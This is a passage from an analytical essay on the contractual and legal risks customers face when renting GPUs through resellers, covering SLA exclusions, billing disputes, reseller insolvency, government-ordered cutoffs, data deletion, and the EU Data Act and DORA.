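Suppose the 256 GPUs stay online but run 20% slower than they should for the whole month. The customer loses the equivalent of 36,864 GPU-hours, worth $165,888, or six times the rent for the day of the outage. The customer would probably get no SLA credit, because Nebius excludes poor benchmark results and reduced network speed, and Atlas Cloud excludes periods when the service is slow but still accessible.

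The customer would have to argue that the reseller did not deliver what it sold. That is fairly easy if the order specified B200s and the machines contain V100s, but hard if the chips are right and the network is poor. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* warns that cloud contracts often use the word "capacity" without defining it, and that suppliers may keep the right to retire or change hardware. A better contract would name the chip, the number of GPUs per server and the network, and set a benchmark that the cluster must pass at delivery and monthly afterwards. The reseller would need the same test in its contract with the host, or it would pay for the host's faults.

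The customer also has to go to the reseller about a wrong bill. If the reseller bills the third customer for 60,000 GPU-hours instead of 40,000, the overcharge at $4.50 per GPU-hour is $90,000. Under terms like CoreWeave's, the customer has 15 days to pay a bill of that size and has to pay before arguing about it. It may not deduct what the supplier owes it, and it pays 1.5% a month on late amounts. Atlas Cloud's records normally prevail over the customer's in a dispute about credits, though it will supply log excerpts on request. CoreWeave also lets customers audit its records in such disputes. The host's log would often settle the matter, but the end customer has no right to see it.

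Britain has dealt with a similar problem in electricity. A landlord who resells electricity to tenants for use in their homes may charge no more than the landlord paid for it, including a share of the standing charge. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has applied this maximum resale price since 2003. A tenant can ask how the landlord worked out the charge and go to court to recover an overcharge with interest.

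Under a price cap of this kind, GPU resellers would lose money on every hour they failed to sell. The reseller in the example bought 368,640 GPU-hours and sold 285,760. If it could charge only the $3.50 an hour it paid, it would lose $290,080, the cost of the unsold hours. The cap is also meant for tenants who cannot choose another supplier, whereas most GPU customers could, at least before the shortage. The other half of the British rule would work well for GPU customers. They could have the right to see how the reseller counted their hours and to recover overcharges with interest, without learning what the host charged the reseller.

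### A reseller that runs out of money

Even at $4.50, the reseller takes in $1,285,920 and owes the host $1,290,240, so it loses $4,320 before paying any staff. Nearly two-thirds of its income comes from the largest customer. If that customer pays late, the reseller cannot pay the host, and the host may disconnect the other two customers even though they have paid on time.

A customer that paid in advance loses the most. The second customer, with 128 GPUs for 20 days, would prepay $276,480. If the reseller failed halfway through, the customer would be owed $138,240. It would normally be an unsecured creditor, so lenders with a claim on the reseller's assets would get paid first and the customer may recover little. Any SLA credits would be worthless because there would be no future service to spend them on. The host owes the customer nothing, even if the reseller never passed on the customer's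 money.

In the United States, a company can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and keep operating while it reorganizes. The filing generally stops a host from ending the reseller's contract without the court's permission, which gives customers some time. The reseller can then choose which contracts to keep. If it drops a customer's contract, the customer has a claim for damages, but again as an unsecured creditor.

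Storj, which has a similar business model, rents spare storage from other people and companies and resells it. In 2024 it bought the GPU cloud Valdi (SiliconANGLE, *Storj Labs buys GPU cloud company Valdi*, 2024). It filed for Chapter 11 on 26 July 2026 and said its service would continue as normal (Winter, *Storj announces voluntary financial restructuring to resolve legacy liabilities*, 2026). Customers had only the company's statement to rely on, so keeping a second copy of their data was a sensible precaution.

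There is little evidence on other failures. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* reported that a small GPU cloud in Munich was in liquidation, based on a Reddit post and a change to the company's name on its website. Bizety named falling rental prices as a likely cause. In 2026, however, H100 rental prices rose 35% between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rising prices help hosts that own their chips, but they reduce the margins of a reseller that buys capacity by the month and has promised its customers a fixed price for a year.

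Hosts can fail as well. In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026), a lawyer at the firm warns that GPU clouds sign 15-year data center leases while their customers commit for at most three years, and sometimes for an hour. If the host fails, the reseller still owes its customers the service but has no machines to provide it. The customer keeps its claim against the reseller unless the contract excuses failures caused by events outside the reseller's control. Morgan Lewis advises customers to check that such a clause does not cover foreseeable shortages.

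A supplier can also leave the market while solvent. CUDO Compute announced in *Planned maintenance* that it would end its public on-demand service during a three-hour window on 25 March 2026 and permanently delete any remaining data. Users had to make their own backups and find another supplier.

### Innocent customers and the 30-day cutoff

Governments can cause the same harm on purpose. The 2024 US proposal includes a 30-day cutoff for foreign resellers that fail to fix their identity checks, so a reseller's other two customers could lose their GPUs because of one suspicious customer.

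Current contracts leave those two customers with little to claim. San Francisco Compute can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect a contract with one of its own suppliers, and the customer still owes its fees. It can also end a customer's access with 10 days' notice, or with none if a government asks. Nebius' *Service Level Agreement* excludes outages caused by a lawful government request, and NVIDIA excludes any suspension that its agreement allows. These terms are understandable because the supplier has to obey the order, but they put the whole loss on customers who did nothing wrong.

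Thirty days would be enough for many customers if they knew about it. The proposal set the deadline for the host but gave the reseller's customers no right to be told, so a reseller hoping for a reprieve could stay silent until the last day. The host could require the reseller to tell its customers on the day the host gives notice, and could post a message on the machines itself if the reseller did not.

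Customers also need time to copy their data. Moving 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.6 days at full speed, and probably longer in practice, so ten days' notice leaves little slack. A host could stop new jobs at the deadline but keep storage readable for another 30 days, which would cost modestly compared with running the GPUs.

The best protection for a customer in the middle of a training run would be a transfer to the host. The machines and data would stay where they were, and the customer would sign a temporary contract with the host at the reseller's price. Similarly, when an energy supplier fails in Britain, Ofgem appoints another company to take over its customers.

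A transfer has difficulties that the energy scheme avoids. The host would have to check the customers' identities first, and the bank reviews cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition took at least a month. An auditor or escrow agent could hold the reseller's customer files and release them to the host only when a cutoff begins. Resellers would fear that a host might cut them off to take their customers, so the contract should allow a transfer only after a government order, a missed payment or a failure to supply. In the United States, a clause triggered by the bankruptcy itself is generally unenforceable.

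Advance notice could also warn the customer the government is worried about. The host can disconnect that customer at once and give the others 30 days' notice, if it knows which machines each customer has. US sanctions officials have often done something similar by issuing general licenses that give other companies a few weeks to wind down their dealings with a newly blocked firm.

### Data left on returned machines

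When a supplier fails, a customer may lose data it needs or leave behind data that somebody else can read. San Francisco Compute has no duty to keep or back up customers' data. CoreWeave allows a recovery period of up to 30 days after a contract ends, then up to 180 days to carry out an instruction to delete, for a total of up to about seven months. In an authorized resale, the right to give that instruction belongs to the reseller, so the end customer depends on the reseller to use it. If the reseller has gone out of business, there may be nobody to give the instruction.

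Data can also leak while the customer is still renting. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) found that many small GPU clouds lacked basic security certifications. Some separated customers on the same physical server only with containers, a light form of separation that attackers have repeatedly broken out of. The researchers recommend virtual machines for shared servers and advise customers to write network isolation into the contract. In a resale chain, that clause is useful only if the reseller's contract with the host also includes it, because the host sets up the network.

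A customer's claim depends on the type of data. If a rival copies its model weights, the customer needs a confidentiality clause in its contract with the reseller to claim for the loss, which SLA credits won't cover. Personal data has much stronger protection in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a reseller that handles personal data for its customer needs the customer's authorization to bring in a host. The reseller must put the same data-protection duties on the host and remains fully liable to the customer if the host fails to meet them. Customers can also protect themselves by encrypting their disks and destroying the key before they return the machines.

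### Laws that reach past the reseller

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch suppliers since September 2025. A supplier may require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, and the supplier must then erase it. If a 30-day switch is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching, including for moving the data out.

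The duties apply to "providers of data processing services", and the definition depends on the service sold, not on who owns the machines. A reseller that rents out GPU capacity under its own contract in the EU is therefore probably bound. The reseller is also the host's customer and can use the same rights against the host. It is less clear whether the duties cover a large cluster reserved for one customer. The Act describes a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain quickly with little human involvement, and a host could argue that 256 dedicated GPUs under a negotiated contract do not fit that description.

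The Data Act protects a customer that wants to leave a supplier that is still operating, but it does not require a host to keep serving a reseller that has stopped paying. A bankrupt reseller may also have no staff to help customers switch. The Act requires suppliers to publish which country's jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under, so the customer can learn something about the host but not its name.

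The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also include the subcontractors that the service really depends on. A bank that rented GPUs from the reseller for fraud detection would probably have to find out the host's name and list it below the reseller. The bank's contract must provide for the return of its data if the reseller becomes insolvent, and for an adequate transition period when the contract ends. Under the detailed rules on subcontracting, the bank must also be able to end the contract if the reseller makes a major change of subcontractor despite the bank's objection.

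These duties apply to the bank, which has to obtain the terms from the reseller, and they give it no claim against the host. A reseller that refuses to name its host cannot easily sell to a bank for this kind of work, which gives it a stronger reason to do so than anything in the FOCUS billing standard.

A customer outside finance can ask for similar terms, though a startup renting 128 GPUs has much less bargaining power than a bank. At little cost, the contract between the host and the reseller could also name end customers as beneficiaries of specific promises, such as 30 days of access to their data after a cutoff. English law has let third parties enforce such a clause since 1999, and US courts generally do so when the contract clearly shows that the parties intended this. The host would take on a small, defined duty that the customer could enforce even after the reseller had gone out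 of business.
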